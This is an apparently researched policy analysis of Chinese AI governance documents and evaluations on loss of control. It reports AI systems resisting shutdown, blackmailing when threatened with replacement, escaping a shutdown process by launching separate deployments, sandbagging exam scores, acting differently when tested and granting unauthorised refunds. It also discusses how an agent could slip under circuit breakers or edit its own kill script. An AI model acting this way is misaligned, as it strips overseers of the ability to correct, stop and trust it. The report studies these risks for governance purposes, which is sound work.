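"Dishonest" here means that a model under pressure contradicts what it states when it is not under pressure. That is relevant to propensity, one of the three conditions for active loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it is quite different from an AI undermining its overseers. Liu and colleagues also carry over a test from the first edition, in which models told to aim for a particular exam score could hide their ability, and stronger models were better at it. This result calls for the same caution, because it shows that models can underperform on request but not whether they would do so unasked.

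Liu and colleagues define "uncontrolled AI research and development" as models that appear to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others, although the term suggests AI systems doing research with nobody in charge. Most of the new tests instead concern agents that change as they store memories, build tools and edit their own instructions.

For the memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, and then a new request. An agent might learn from such a record that refunds bring high ratings, and then offer one without authorisation. Without these records, ten of the 11 models behaved safely in every customer service case. With them, ten of the 11 behaved unsafely in 90% or 100% of those cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet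 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. The test was small, with about ten cases per field, so a single answer moves a score by about ten points. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which answers were unsafe.

In a larger set of 371 tool tests, agents searching for code online came across software containing malicious instructions. After self-improvement, the models failed to refuse it in 82% to 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues then added a written safety reminder, and concluded from the memory and tool tests together that such reminders give "only superficial protection". Their figures for malicious code are more mixed. The reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to under 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, but made almost no difference to Moonshot's Kimi K2 or to Seed-OSS-36B.

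Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and subjected each to 30 attacks with hidden or deceptive instructions. Unexpectedly, all four resisted slightly or considerably better than before. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, the share of successful attacks fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many posts about security on the site, so agents might have picked up worse behavior on a forum with different posts.

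An unauthorised refund would count as loss of control only under a definition as broad as Li Qiang's, because the owner can cancel the refund and switch off the agent. These tests are relevant to the larger risk because the agents gradually started breaking the rules by learning from their own success, without anyone telling them to.

**Self-replication.** For this test the laboratory placed an agent on a cluster of computers and told it to keep its service available. An automated process kept shutting down the running instances of that service. The agent could respond by adding instances to its existing deployment, which the process would go on shrinking, or by setting up a separate one beyond its reach. Liu and colleagues call the second option an escape. They tested 21 model variants, all of them older than the models in the memory and tool tests. These are some of the results, as percentages:

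| Model | Launched at least one new instance | Set up a separate deployment | Expanded past three instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 21 variants never escaped, but this is only partly reassuring because many of them tried to save the service and failed. Qwen2.5-72B kept adding instances to the doomed deployment even as they disappeared. A more capable model with the same tendency would presumably have escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash worried the researchers most because it used far more resources than it needed and still usually failed.

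The test's design makes it hard to tell whether any of these models wanted to survive, or would have copied itself for its own reasons. The instructions said the agent "must take appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and the scoring counted escape as completing the task. The agent also already had permission to create deployments. So the test measures whether a model will copy itself when copying is the best way to do its job, which is useful to know because real operators give agents jobs like this. The first edition reported behavior closer to disobedience. For some models, a threat of shutdown could bring back the intention to replicate even though the instructions prohibited replication.

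Researchers at other members are also building tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a set of evaluations for frontier risks. Its team includes Zeng Yi and spans Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation.

### CAICT's report

CAICT considers the same risk from an industry perspective. Its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), warns that large models raise problems beyond ordinary security flaws, including models misjudging situations on their own, failures of value alignment, and "even technical loss of control" (技术失控). The report does not define the last term, but "even" (甚至) marks it as the extreme case, and its place next to alignment failures suggests a meaning closer to the international one than to a malfunctioning robot.

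CAICT gives its evidence a few pages later, under a heading about growing capabilities and the difficulty of keeping models safe and controllable. It cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being explicitly told to allow it. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario in which it faced shutdown, and research suggesting that some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. These are examples of AI systems working against human oversight, and CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, presents them to Chinese companies as a current problem.

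CAICT's own measurements in the report are of hallucination, which occurred in more than 10% of outputs from language models and more than 30% from models that also handle images or other media. The safety benchmark CAICT runs with more than 30 organisations has over a million test items, which the report groups under red lines, data security and social ethics. The report gives no results for the benchmark's new frontier category. To test autonomy, CAICT recommends methods from Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI, such as disguising a test as a routine task or monitoring a model's written reasoning.

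In the report's outlook, CAICT expects short- and medium-term work to centre on tracing AI-generated content, making models explainable, managing risk inside companies and writing tests for particular industries. Only in the "distant future" does it expect AI that surpasses human intelligence and may even become self-aware, at which point nobody can be sure that its behaviour will match humanity's core interests. The 2024 framework also mentioned self-awareness alongside loss of control. CAICT does not explain why it places this risk in the distant future when it illustrates the same risk with models already on sale.

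## The 2025 framework: preventing loss of control becomes a principle

In 2024, TC260 gave AI takeover one sentence at the end of the framework's list of risks. In the second version, released on September 15, 2025, it rewrote the takeover scenario and added a governing principle near the front of the document. A Reuters report in The Straits Times translates the principle as "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

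In the preface, TC260 explains that it revised the text after only a year because AI breakthroughs had been "beyond expectation", as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily. The committee points above all to stronger reasoning models and small open models that made AI much easier to deploy. The new version had no more legal force than the old one. In its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, the CAC called it a "technical document" of the committee.

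### The fifth principle and its commentators

The four older principles call for prudent and inclusive oversight, agile responses to risk, a combination of technology and management, and open cooperation. They mostly describe how to govern, whereas the fifth names an outcome to prevent. TC260 kept the fifth principle in 2026 under the heading 可信应用、防范失控, which uses the word *shikong* (失控) for that outcome. On its own, the heading could mean very little, because *shikong* covers malfunction and "trustworthy application" (可信应用) sounds like advice on making dependable products.

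Commentary on the CAC's website supports a more serious reading. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote there that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival and development and keep AI firmly under human control. Reuters describes a commentary on the same website that makes the same point and refers to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". Reuters does not name the author, but its paraphrase is so close to Jiang's account that both are probably describing the same text. "Breaking loose" is a much narrower phrase than *shikong* and would not cover a warehouse robot that crashes into a shelf.

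Sheehan and Singer quote another passage from Hong, who considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes and said the new version brought "existential risks" into policy. His two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control. Hong overstates the novelty, since the 2024 version mentioned both dangers. He also groups a risk from criminals with a risk from AI itself, as the framework does when it refers to "loss of control" over weapons knowledge. Jiang does the same under the subheading "Preventing loss of control", where the main example of a threat is terrorists learning to make weapons.

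The other commentary is by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Jiang reports that Wang saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. Wang described the framework's bottom line as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The third is an unusual addition to two standard concerns of the Chinese state.

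The CAC was evidently comfortable publishing talk of human extinction under its own name, which is not apparent from the framework's heading. But Hong and Wang are scholars, and their commentaries do not bind the regulator. Sheehan and Singer find such explainers useful for seeing how influential experts read the document, but less reliable as a guide to future regulation. Another expert, Wen Yuheng, described the 2025 version without mentioning loss of control. In the state television interview republished by 杭州网 in 2026, Wen said its main additions were wider social risks, including those to employment and ethics, and basic principles for trustworthy AI.

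### A sudden leap in intelligence

The 2024 scenario began with AI acquiring resources. The 2025 version adds a leap in intelligence before that step. In Jiang's translation, TC260 writes that AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", acquire external resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so create a risk of "vying with humanity for control". TC260 still qualifies the whole sentence with "it cannot be excluded".

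The leap makes the scenario more specific and harder to prepare for. If AI improved steadily, a regulator could test each new model, notice that models were getting better at copying themselves, and tighten the rules before the ability became dangerous. After a sudden leap, the latest test results would no longer show what the system could do. TC260 does not explain in this sentence what would cause a leap, so a developer can't tell whether to look for it during training, after an update or in a system already in use.

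In Jiang's English translation, the preface also uses "beyond expectation" to describe the progress that led to the revision. AI had just spent a year exceeding the drafters' expectations, so a larger surprise may have seemed less far-fetched to them than it had in 2024. This is only an inference from a repeated phrase, but the older text doesn't mention the leap, and the preface offers the most obvious explanation for why it was added.

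The scenario also moved to a different risk class. The 2024 version had only inherent and application risks, and it listed the scenario as an ethical risk under application risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version added a third class, derivative risks, for the broader effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment. (SESEC is a project that posts a European standards expert to China.) Ethical concerns such as bias now belong to this class, and Jiang reports that the takeover scenario does too. It seems to have moved with the other ethical risks.

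The framework puts loss of control in a new class of risks, alongside falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water supplies, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, and upheaval in attitudes to employment, childbirth and education. Wang welcomed the new class because it extends AI governance beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to social structures and human survival. A struggle between AI and humanity does belong with society-wide effects if risks are classed by how much damage they could do.

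A leap in AI's intelligence fits poorly among the side effects of widespread adoption because it has a different cause. Unemployment and electricity use grow as more people and companies adopt AI, so a government can watch them build up. A leap in intelligence could happen to one model in one laboratory before the public has ever used it, so anyone who treats it as a side effect of adoption may look for it too late.

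### Would the controls work on a system that resists?

The 2025 version does much more to address this scenario than the emergency measures of 2024 did. TC260 added an appendix on the principles of trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer report that it lists human control first. The appendix calls for a "human control system" at critical stages of AI systems, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 also proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

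These demands extend to companies that train models, not only to the users in key sectors covered by the clearest 2024 provision, so developers can no longer assume that human control is their customers' responsibility. TC260 reorganised its guidance around an AI system's life cycle, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. The appendix refers to critical stages of AI systems without limiting them to settings such as hospitals or power stations.

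**Final decision authority** works well against ordinary mistakes. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose because someone mistyped a number, a doctor who has to approve each prescription can refuse it, and the system does nothing to stop the doctor.

Human approval helps against a system that resists correction only if the system can't bypass it. An engineer may have the final say over a coding agent's changes, but if the agent holds the password for publishing software, it can publish without asking. The engineer also needs accurate information, which may come from the agent itself. In TC260's scenario, AI acquires resources before it competes for control. It could acquire them through many small purchases and permissions, none of which looks like a "critical stage".

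People can also give up this authority even if the AI does not resist them. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations a day and has never rejected one makes the final decision only formally. This is the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside.

**Circuit breakers.** An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current passes a limit, and stock exchanges use the same name for rules that halt trading after a steep fall. An AI circuit breaker would presumably stop a system when some measurement passed a limit, such as the number of transactions it made in a minute. This works well against a program stuck in a loop, because the fault raises the number sharply and the program does nothing to hide it. A capable system that had learned the limit and was acting to keep running could stay just below it.

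With **one-click control**, a person decides when to stop the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares TC260's proposal with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Only the European article is binding, so the paper's claim that TC260 "mandates" these controls is too strong.

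Whether a stop button works on an AI that resists shutdown depends mostly on where the button is. Suppose an operator stops an agent by running a script stored on the same computer as the agent's other files. If the agent can edit those files, it can edit the script. Some models have done this in tests that TC260 cited a year later. If the operator instead cuts off the machine from outside, through an account the agent cannot enter, the agent cannot prevent the shutdown. The Singapore Consensus cites similar advice from Singapore's media and technology regulator, which recommended in a case study of the AI agent OpenClaw that kill switches sit in a separate layer the agent cannot tamper with. TC260's phrase "one-click control" would cover both designs, although the first is little use against an AI that resists shutdown.

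Even a well-placed shutdown button can stop only the copies its owner controls. In TC260's scenario, the AI replicates itself before it struggles for control, so some copies may already be out of reach. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create the same problem even if the AI does not misbehave.

TC260 paid new attention to open models in 2025. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warns that defects in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train malicious versions. As a technical response, TC260 proposes strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread, but Sheehan and Singer find this response unsatisfying.

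According to Jiang, the appendix also requires value alignment. This is the only measure that would address the cause of resistance to correction, because a system that shared its operators' aims would let them correct it. But a system that only appears to share those aims may pass the same tests. In China, "values" also has a political meaning. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company could reasonably think it had met the alignment requirement by making its chatbot avoid forbidden subjects.

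**Removing dangerous knowledge.** To prevent the misuse of AI for weapons, TC260 asks developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. This measure was designed with terrorists in mind, but it could also help against an uncontrolled AI. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen has one fewer way to threaten people. However, TC260 notes that some models can use retrieval-augmented generation to look up information outside their training data. With access to the right sources, such a model could recover much of what its developers had left out.

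Nearly all these controls also depend on someone noticing the danger in time. A deceptive system won't look like an "extreme situation" until it is hard to stop. The same document's proposal for a national system to assess AI safety therefore has some importance. Sheehan and Singer highlight this proposal, but in October 2025 they considered the science of AI safety assessment immature everywhere and China's evaluation of frontier risks less advanced than that of the United States.

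### How the risk grades work

The other large addition is a scheme for grading risks. The 2024 version only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. The 2025 version grades risks by three factors, which Sheehan and Singer list as the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. SESEC lists five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The scheme is meant to match safety measures to the danger, and TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields.

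Suppose an AI agent balances electricity supply and switches power lines for a provincial grid. Scoring each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous, helps show how the factors interact. The scale and scores here are illustrative and do not come from TC260.

1. **Nature of the application.** Electricity is critical infrastructure, and a bad decision could cut off hospitals. Score: 5.
2. **Level of intelligence.** The agent can plan and carry out several steps on its own, but only in one line of work. Score: 3.
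3. **Scale.** The grid serves millions of people in one province. Score: 4.
4. **Overall grade.** If the energy regulator goes by the highest score, the grade is 5, extremely serious. If it takes the average, the grade is 4, major.

The choice of rule makes only a modest difference for the power grid. It matters far more for the kind of system in TC260's takeover scenario. Imagine an extremely capable model that a company is still testing in its laboratory, with no customers:

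| | Grid agent | Unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature of the application | 5 | 1 |
| Level of intelligence | 3 | 5 |
| Scale | 4 | 1 |
| Grade by highest score | 5 (extremely serious) | 5 (extremely serious) |
| Grade by average | 4 (major) | 2.3 (moderate) |

Averaging puts the unreleased model two grades below the grid agent, although the unreleased model is more likely to undergo the leap that TC260 warns about. Only one of the three factors measures what an AI system can do, while the other two measure how people use it. Such a scheme is sensible for deciding how carefully to supervise AI in banks, schools and power stations. To be useful against loss of control, it would need a rule that puts any system with a high enough level of intelligence in the top grade, regardless of the other two factors.

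It would also need frequent regrading. If an update raised the grid agent's intelligence score from 3 to 5, its average would rise to 4.7, close to the top grade, but its operator would keep applying the old safeguards until someone reassessed it.

After the framework was published, TC260 began preparing a standard titled "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", according to SESEC. The title suggests that TC260 had everyday uses in mind, since a model in a laboratory may not count as an application. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", which seems fair, since sector regulators still have to fill in the details.

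### Domestic or foreign readers?

The new principle is better evidence of what Chinese experts think, and of what rules may follow, if TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. If the framework is mainly diplomacy, TC260 may have included "preventing loss of control" to appeal to foreign governments.

Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is written mainly for a domestic audience of standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. They cite the standards that followed the first version and the timing of the second. The CAC released the second version during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. That meeting was an ideal occasion to draw foreign diplomats' attention to the framework's warning about AI takeover, but China instead presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative",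 which Sheehan and Singer describe as a rather vague call for other countries to copy China's methods for spreading AI through the economy.

The grading scheme supports their case, since it sets tasks for Chinese sector regulators and is of little use to a foreign diplomat. Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to keep to its domestic system while a new international AI organisation, then still being planned, represented China abroad.

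There is evidence on the other side, and Sheehan and Singer acknowledge much of it. Like the first version, the second came with an official English translation. According to the introduction to the first version in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), one purpose of the framework is to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. In the second version, TC260 calls for sharing information on AI threats across borders and, according to Geopolitechs, for developing global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS and the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC.

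Chinese officials and state media also promoted the 2025 version to foreigners. On its release, an official from CNCERT, which coordinated the drafting, said the framework would support cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, China Daily reported. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, presented it to English readers of the state-run Science and Technology Daily as a response to the opportunities and risks of fast-moving AI. Hong Yanqing told Chinese readers that it brought China closer to international norms on trustworthy AI and showed a willingness to cooperate.

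Sheehan and Singer are probably right about the document as a whole. Foreign readers do not need dozens of pages on deployment checks and record-keeping, and translating a text written for use at home is an easy way to get diplomatic value from it. Their argument is weaker for the loss-of-control passages, which are the most similar to what foreign scientists and governments were already saying and were of the least practical use to Chinese regulators in 2025. TC260 could have written the grading scheme for ministries in Beijing and still chosen the wording of the fifth principle with both domestic and foreign readers in mind.

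## From framework to rules: AI agents and technical standards

TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, but companies did not have to act on it. AI agents gave Chinese regulators a practical reason to go further, since an agent can send messages, spend money and delete files before anyone has checked its work. By December 2026, Chinese bodies had produced guidelines, practice guides and voluntary standards for agents, and had begun work on a compulsory standard due at the end of 2027.

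### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The CAC, the economic planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for AI agents on May 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They are officially "implementation opinions", a kind of policy document that sets out how government departments should carry out a plan from above, in this case the State Council's "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy.

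The guidelines don't bind developers as a regulation would. The part on security, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, sets no fines or deadlines, and much of it lists things to study, explore or encourage. The three agencies also have a strong reason to go easy on companies, since the initiative's target is more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. A CAC official cites this target in *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

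The security risks listed in item 8 are data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". The agencies do not define the last term, but in this list it most naturally means that an agent has broken down or that an attacker has taken it over.

The CAC official described something slightly different, which can happen without an attacker. Sinocism gives the phrase as "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控). The official listed it beside unauthorised actions and attributed it to agents' high autonomy and broad permissions. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, went further at a security conference that summer. According to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Zhao argued that the risk had grown from "technical failure" to "decisions out of control" (决策失控), because an agent knocked off course may act against human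 expectations with unpredictable results. Zhao's description is the closest of the three to the international definition, but Zhao no longer speaks for the ministry.

Item 2 of the guidelines, on improving the tools for building agents, calls for the development of products, such as anomaly detectors, that would strengthen the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports this as a requirement on developers, but the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside its translation, does not make anyone responsible. A start-up could therefore sell an agent without any of these products and not clearly violate the guidelines.

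The four steps are still sensible. If an agent in an accounts department started paying invoices twice, monitoring software would detect the unusual payments, a manager would pause the agent, the bank's system would reject further transfers, and the firm would get its money back. The last step matters because switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done.

The agencies aim these tools at "non-compliant" (非合规) behaviour, which differs from behaviour that people cannot control. An agent that writes a banned political essay at its user's request is non-compliant, even though it is obeying its user. There may also be no rule against an agent quietly collecting more computing power than it needs.

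Item 6 is the most specific provision on human control. The agencies want developers and regulators to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

The agencies do not say which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs lists questions that still have to be settled, including whether an agent may make payments, delete files, approve loans or control industrial equipment. It is also hard for a user to exercise the final say over an action that takes a fraction of a second. The user would need to be able to set limits beforehand or reverse the result, and the guidelines guarantee neither.

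How strictly regulators supervise an agent depends on where people use it. Under item 11, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators will decide which uses to permit in sensitive fields, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. Agents used for entertainment and office work face lighter oversight, mainly through self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and industry. This approach has the same weakness as the 2025 framework's grading scheme: it would count a very capable coding agent in an ordinary office as low-risk.

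Many Chinese experts would not see this as a serious gap. According to Geopolitechs, they think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose computing quotas, credit limits, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. This answers the more careless scenarios well, but only if the limits hold, and they did not when Kimi K3 bypassed its British test environment.

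### What TC260-005 asks of a developer

On May 19, TC260 published the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, a practice guide numbered TC260-005. The committee had released a draft only about a month earlier, on April 17, and closed comments on April 26, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

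SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation of TC260's summary, lists nine principles. The seventh is to ensure control and trustworthiness, explained as "Control Remains with Humans". The minimum requirements also list maintaining human control first, before preventing misuse of data and protecting vulnerable groups.

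TC260 asks developers to be extremely cautious, keep their applications transparent and controllable, make actions traceable and avoid "focusing solely on metrics". It asks service providers to let people opt out and to set up emergency intervention. It asks users to use AI rationally and protect themselves.

For a developer, the principle means building a product whose actions a person can see, direct and trace afterwards. The advice on metrics is also relevant to loss of control, because a developer who rewards an agent only for closing customer complaints may get one that closes them without solving anything. TC260's advice gives developers a reason to check for this before release. However, the summary includes no test for whether a product is controllable enough. It also assigns emergency intervention to the service provider, who may not be able to change the model.

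Part of the guide concerns people who trust AI too much. *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (Mok, 2026) summarises this part as advice to avoid "blind reliance" and retain human judgment. TC260 also lists overreliance among the ethical effects of AI. The advice addresses passive loss of control, but a company could follow it fully and still sell an agent that ignores a stop command.

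The guide adds no legal duties. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes it as a general reference that builds on existing law and common industry practice and is meant especially to help smaller companies.

### The standards programme

TC260's draft system of January 2025 was a map of the standards that China had or would need in order to carry out the first framework. Sheehan and Singer reported that by October 2025 the standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Work on agents and on risk grading came later, and most of it is still voluntary or unfinished:

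| Date | Document | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Software industry association's standard on the security of agents' actions | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | TC260's general guide to AI application security | Draft guidance |
| May 2026 | TC260-005 on ethics and safety | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Eight national documents on connecting agents | Guidance |
| June 2026 | National standard on the security of agent applications | Compulsory, but only planned |
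| July 2026 | TC260's guide to deploying and using agents | Guidance |
| July 2026 | Standard on classifying and grading AI application risks | Draft |
| July 2026 | TC260's guide to the security of agent interactions | Draft guidance |

The draft risk-grading standard appeared about ten months after TC260 invited organisations to help write it, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's expectation that the framework would quickly lead to binding rules therefore looks optimistic for risk grading, though it looks right for labelling.

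The eight documents on connecting agents are mainly about compatibility, but they could also help operators control agents. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) explains that they give agents identity codes, accounts and credentials, so that a system can check which agent it is dealing with. An operator who can identify an agent has a better chance of tracing what it did and cutting off its access. The scheme would help much less with an unauthorised copy, which would either have no credentials or use those of the original.

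TC260's guide to deploying agents, which went through a two-week consultation in the spring, is for the people and organisations that use them. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as covering assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), based a checklist on it that advises users to choose an agent with built-in safety mechanisms, download it from an official source, check that nobody has altered the installation file, and avoid products with obvious and unreasonable security risks. This is good advice against malware and careless installation, but it leaves the safety of the underlying model to whoever built it.

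The totals can overstate how much of this work concerns safety. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports almost 200 key AI standards, and Yicai reports 146 national projects under a government plan. Those projects include compilers, computing infrastructure and AI models for steel and construction, as well as security standards for fields such as finance and health.

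In November 2026, CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents, with 20 founding members. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, four of which concern connecting agents, making them compatible, spreading them through industry and widening access. The security measure covers vulnerabilities and malicious attacks. As listed, none of the eight commits companies to ensuring that people can stop an agent.

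### Does a developer have to test for loss of control?

No Chinese rule adopted by late 2026 appears to require a developer to test a model or agent for loss of control before releasing it. TC260's frameworks and practice guides recommend safety testing but cannot compel it. Under the agent guidelines, regulators would set the details of testing in sensitive sectors. The guidelines propose only to "explore" a system for evaluating agent security.

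China does have mandatory pre-release controls for content. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Under TC260's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements*, which companies follow when they prepare these filings, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse.

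Chinese regulators know how to make a company test its model and reach a set score. They have done this for politically sensitive answers but not for resistance to shutdown or unauthorised copying. Politics explains much of the difference, and the difficulty of testing explains some of the rest. A tester can read an answer about Tiananmen and mark it, but it is much harder to judge whether an agent would evade its operators in a situation nobody has tried yet. A pass mark of 95% would also mean little if the remaining 5% included an escape.

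Ethics review is the nearest thing to a general check before release. Under the draft rules, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, companies, universities and other developers would have to set up an ethics committee or pay for an outside one. The committee would confirm that the technology did not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China issued a final trial version in April 2026. A conscientious committee could ask for evidence that an agent obeys a stop command, since an agent that doesn't might endanger lives. But a committee's approval is not a technical test, and a committee inside the company has an interest in letting the product go ahead.

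Developers can test their own systems or hire others to do it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow third-party safety assessments and anticipate audits of open models by outside bodies and security researchers, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Under item 12 of the agent guidelines, outside testers would assess agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, partly to help customers choose between products.

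The company mostly decides what to do after a failure. The guidelines mention recalls in sensitive sectors and a voluntary industry credit system that could penalise firms for hiding defects. They do not specify any result that would require a developer to stop training a model or hold back an agent.

A compulsory standard now in preparation could change this. On June 27, 2026, China's standards administration (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", one of 29 compulsory standards on its list. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT have 18 months to write it under the CAC and TC260. China's Standardization Law bans the sale or provision of products and services that fail a compulsory standard, so this one could keep unsafe agents off the market.

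Its planned scope is promising but narrow. According to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), the standard should turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check, and serve as a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The article lists "loss of control over permissions" (权限失控) and drift from the intended purpose among the threats that agents pose. Tests for these two threats would be China's first compulsory tests to directly concern whether an agent stays under human direction. But the standard is for agents offered to the public, so a developer could still run a far more capable agent inside its own laboratory.

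### An agent deletes files it was told to keep

Suppose an employee of a small architecture firm asks an agent to free up space on the office server and tells it to keep the folder of signed contracts. The agent deletes the folder because it is the largest one. These are the main provisions that apply:

| Provision | What it asks for in this case | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent guidelines, item 6 | The agent stays within the user's authorisation, and the user has the final say on deletion | Policy guidance |
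| Agent guidelines, items 2 and 10 | Tools that notice the deletion, block it and restore the files | Policy guidance |
| Agent guidelines, item 7 | Built-in rules and guardrails that prevent the deletion | Policy guidance |
| TC260-005 | A controllable, traceable product from the developer and emergency intervention from the service provider | Reference |
| TC260's deployment guide | Care by the firm in choosing, installing and running the agent | Practical guidance |
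| Data protection law | Protection of any personal information in the contracts | Binding |

This clearly breaches item 6, because the agent did exactly what the user had prohibited. But the agent was doing office work, so it falls into the lightly supervised group, and only the developer would have assessed it. If the agent had deleted patient records in a hospital, and regulators had treated that use as sensitive, they could have required filing and testing beforehand and a recall afterwards.

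The most useful protection, and a simpler one than any of this, would have been for the firm to give the agent read-only access to the contracts. The files would then have survived even if the agent had completely misunderstood the instruction. In April 2026 CAICT's industry alliance, the AIIA, published a guide to OpenClaw and similar agents, which can run commands and reach the files on a user's computer. One of the guide's three principles is that people should be able to control an agent's permissions.

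Whether the only binding provisions in the table apply depends on what was in the folder. The law firm Reed Smith warns that companies using agents in China may face risks under existing laws. But data protection duties are not rules about control, and they would apply in much the same way if an employee had carelessly deleted the contracts.

The firm would also want to know why it happened. The agent may have misread the instruction, followed a malicious command hidden in a document, or understood the instruction but ignored it because deleting the folder was the quickest way to free up space. Only the third would worry someone concerned about AI escaping human control, and only good records of the agent's actions could help the firm tell which of these happened. That makes traceability one of the more valuable requirements in TC260-005, as long as the agent cannot edit its own records.

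If the employee had noticed the deletion halfway through and pressed stop, but the agent had carried on, the case would be much closer to what Bengio and colleagues mean by a system undermining control. The agent would still count as an office agent under the May guidelines, with the same self-assessment and light supervision, because the agencies grade agents by where people use them and have no stricter category for agents that resist being stopped.

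## What Xi Jinping and other senior officials have said

Leaders usually set the vocabulary of Chinese policy, but the committee TC260 raised loss of control first, in a sentence about AI seizing control that it published in September 2024. As far as outside observers know, Xi Jinping did not apply the word *shikong* ("loss of control") to AI in public until July 2026. By then he had been asking for "controllable" AI for more than a year without explaining what might get out of control.

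### The Politburo sessions

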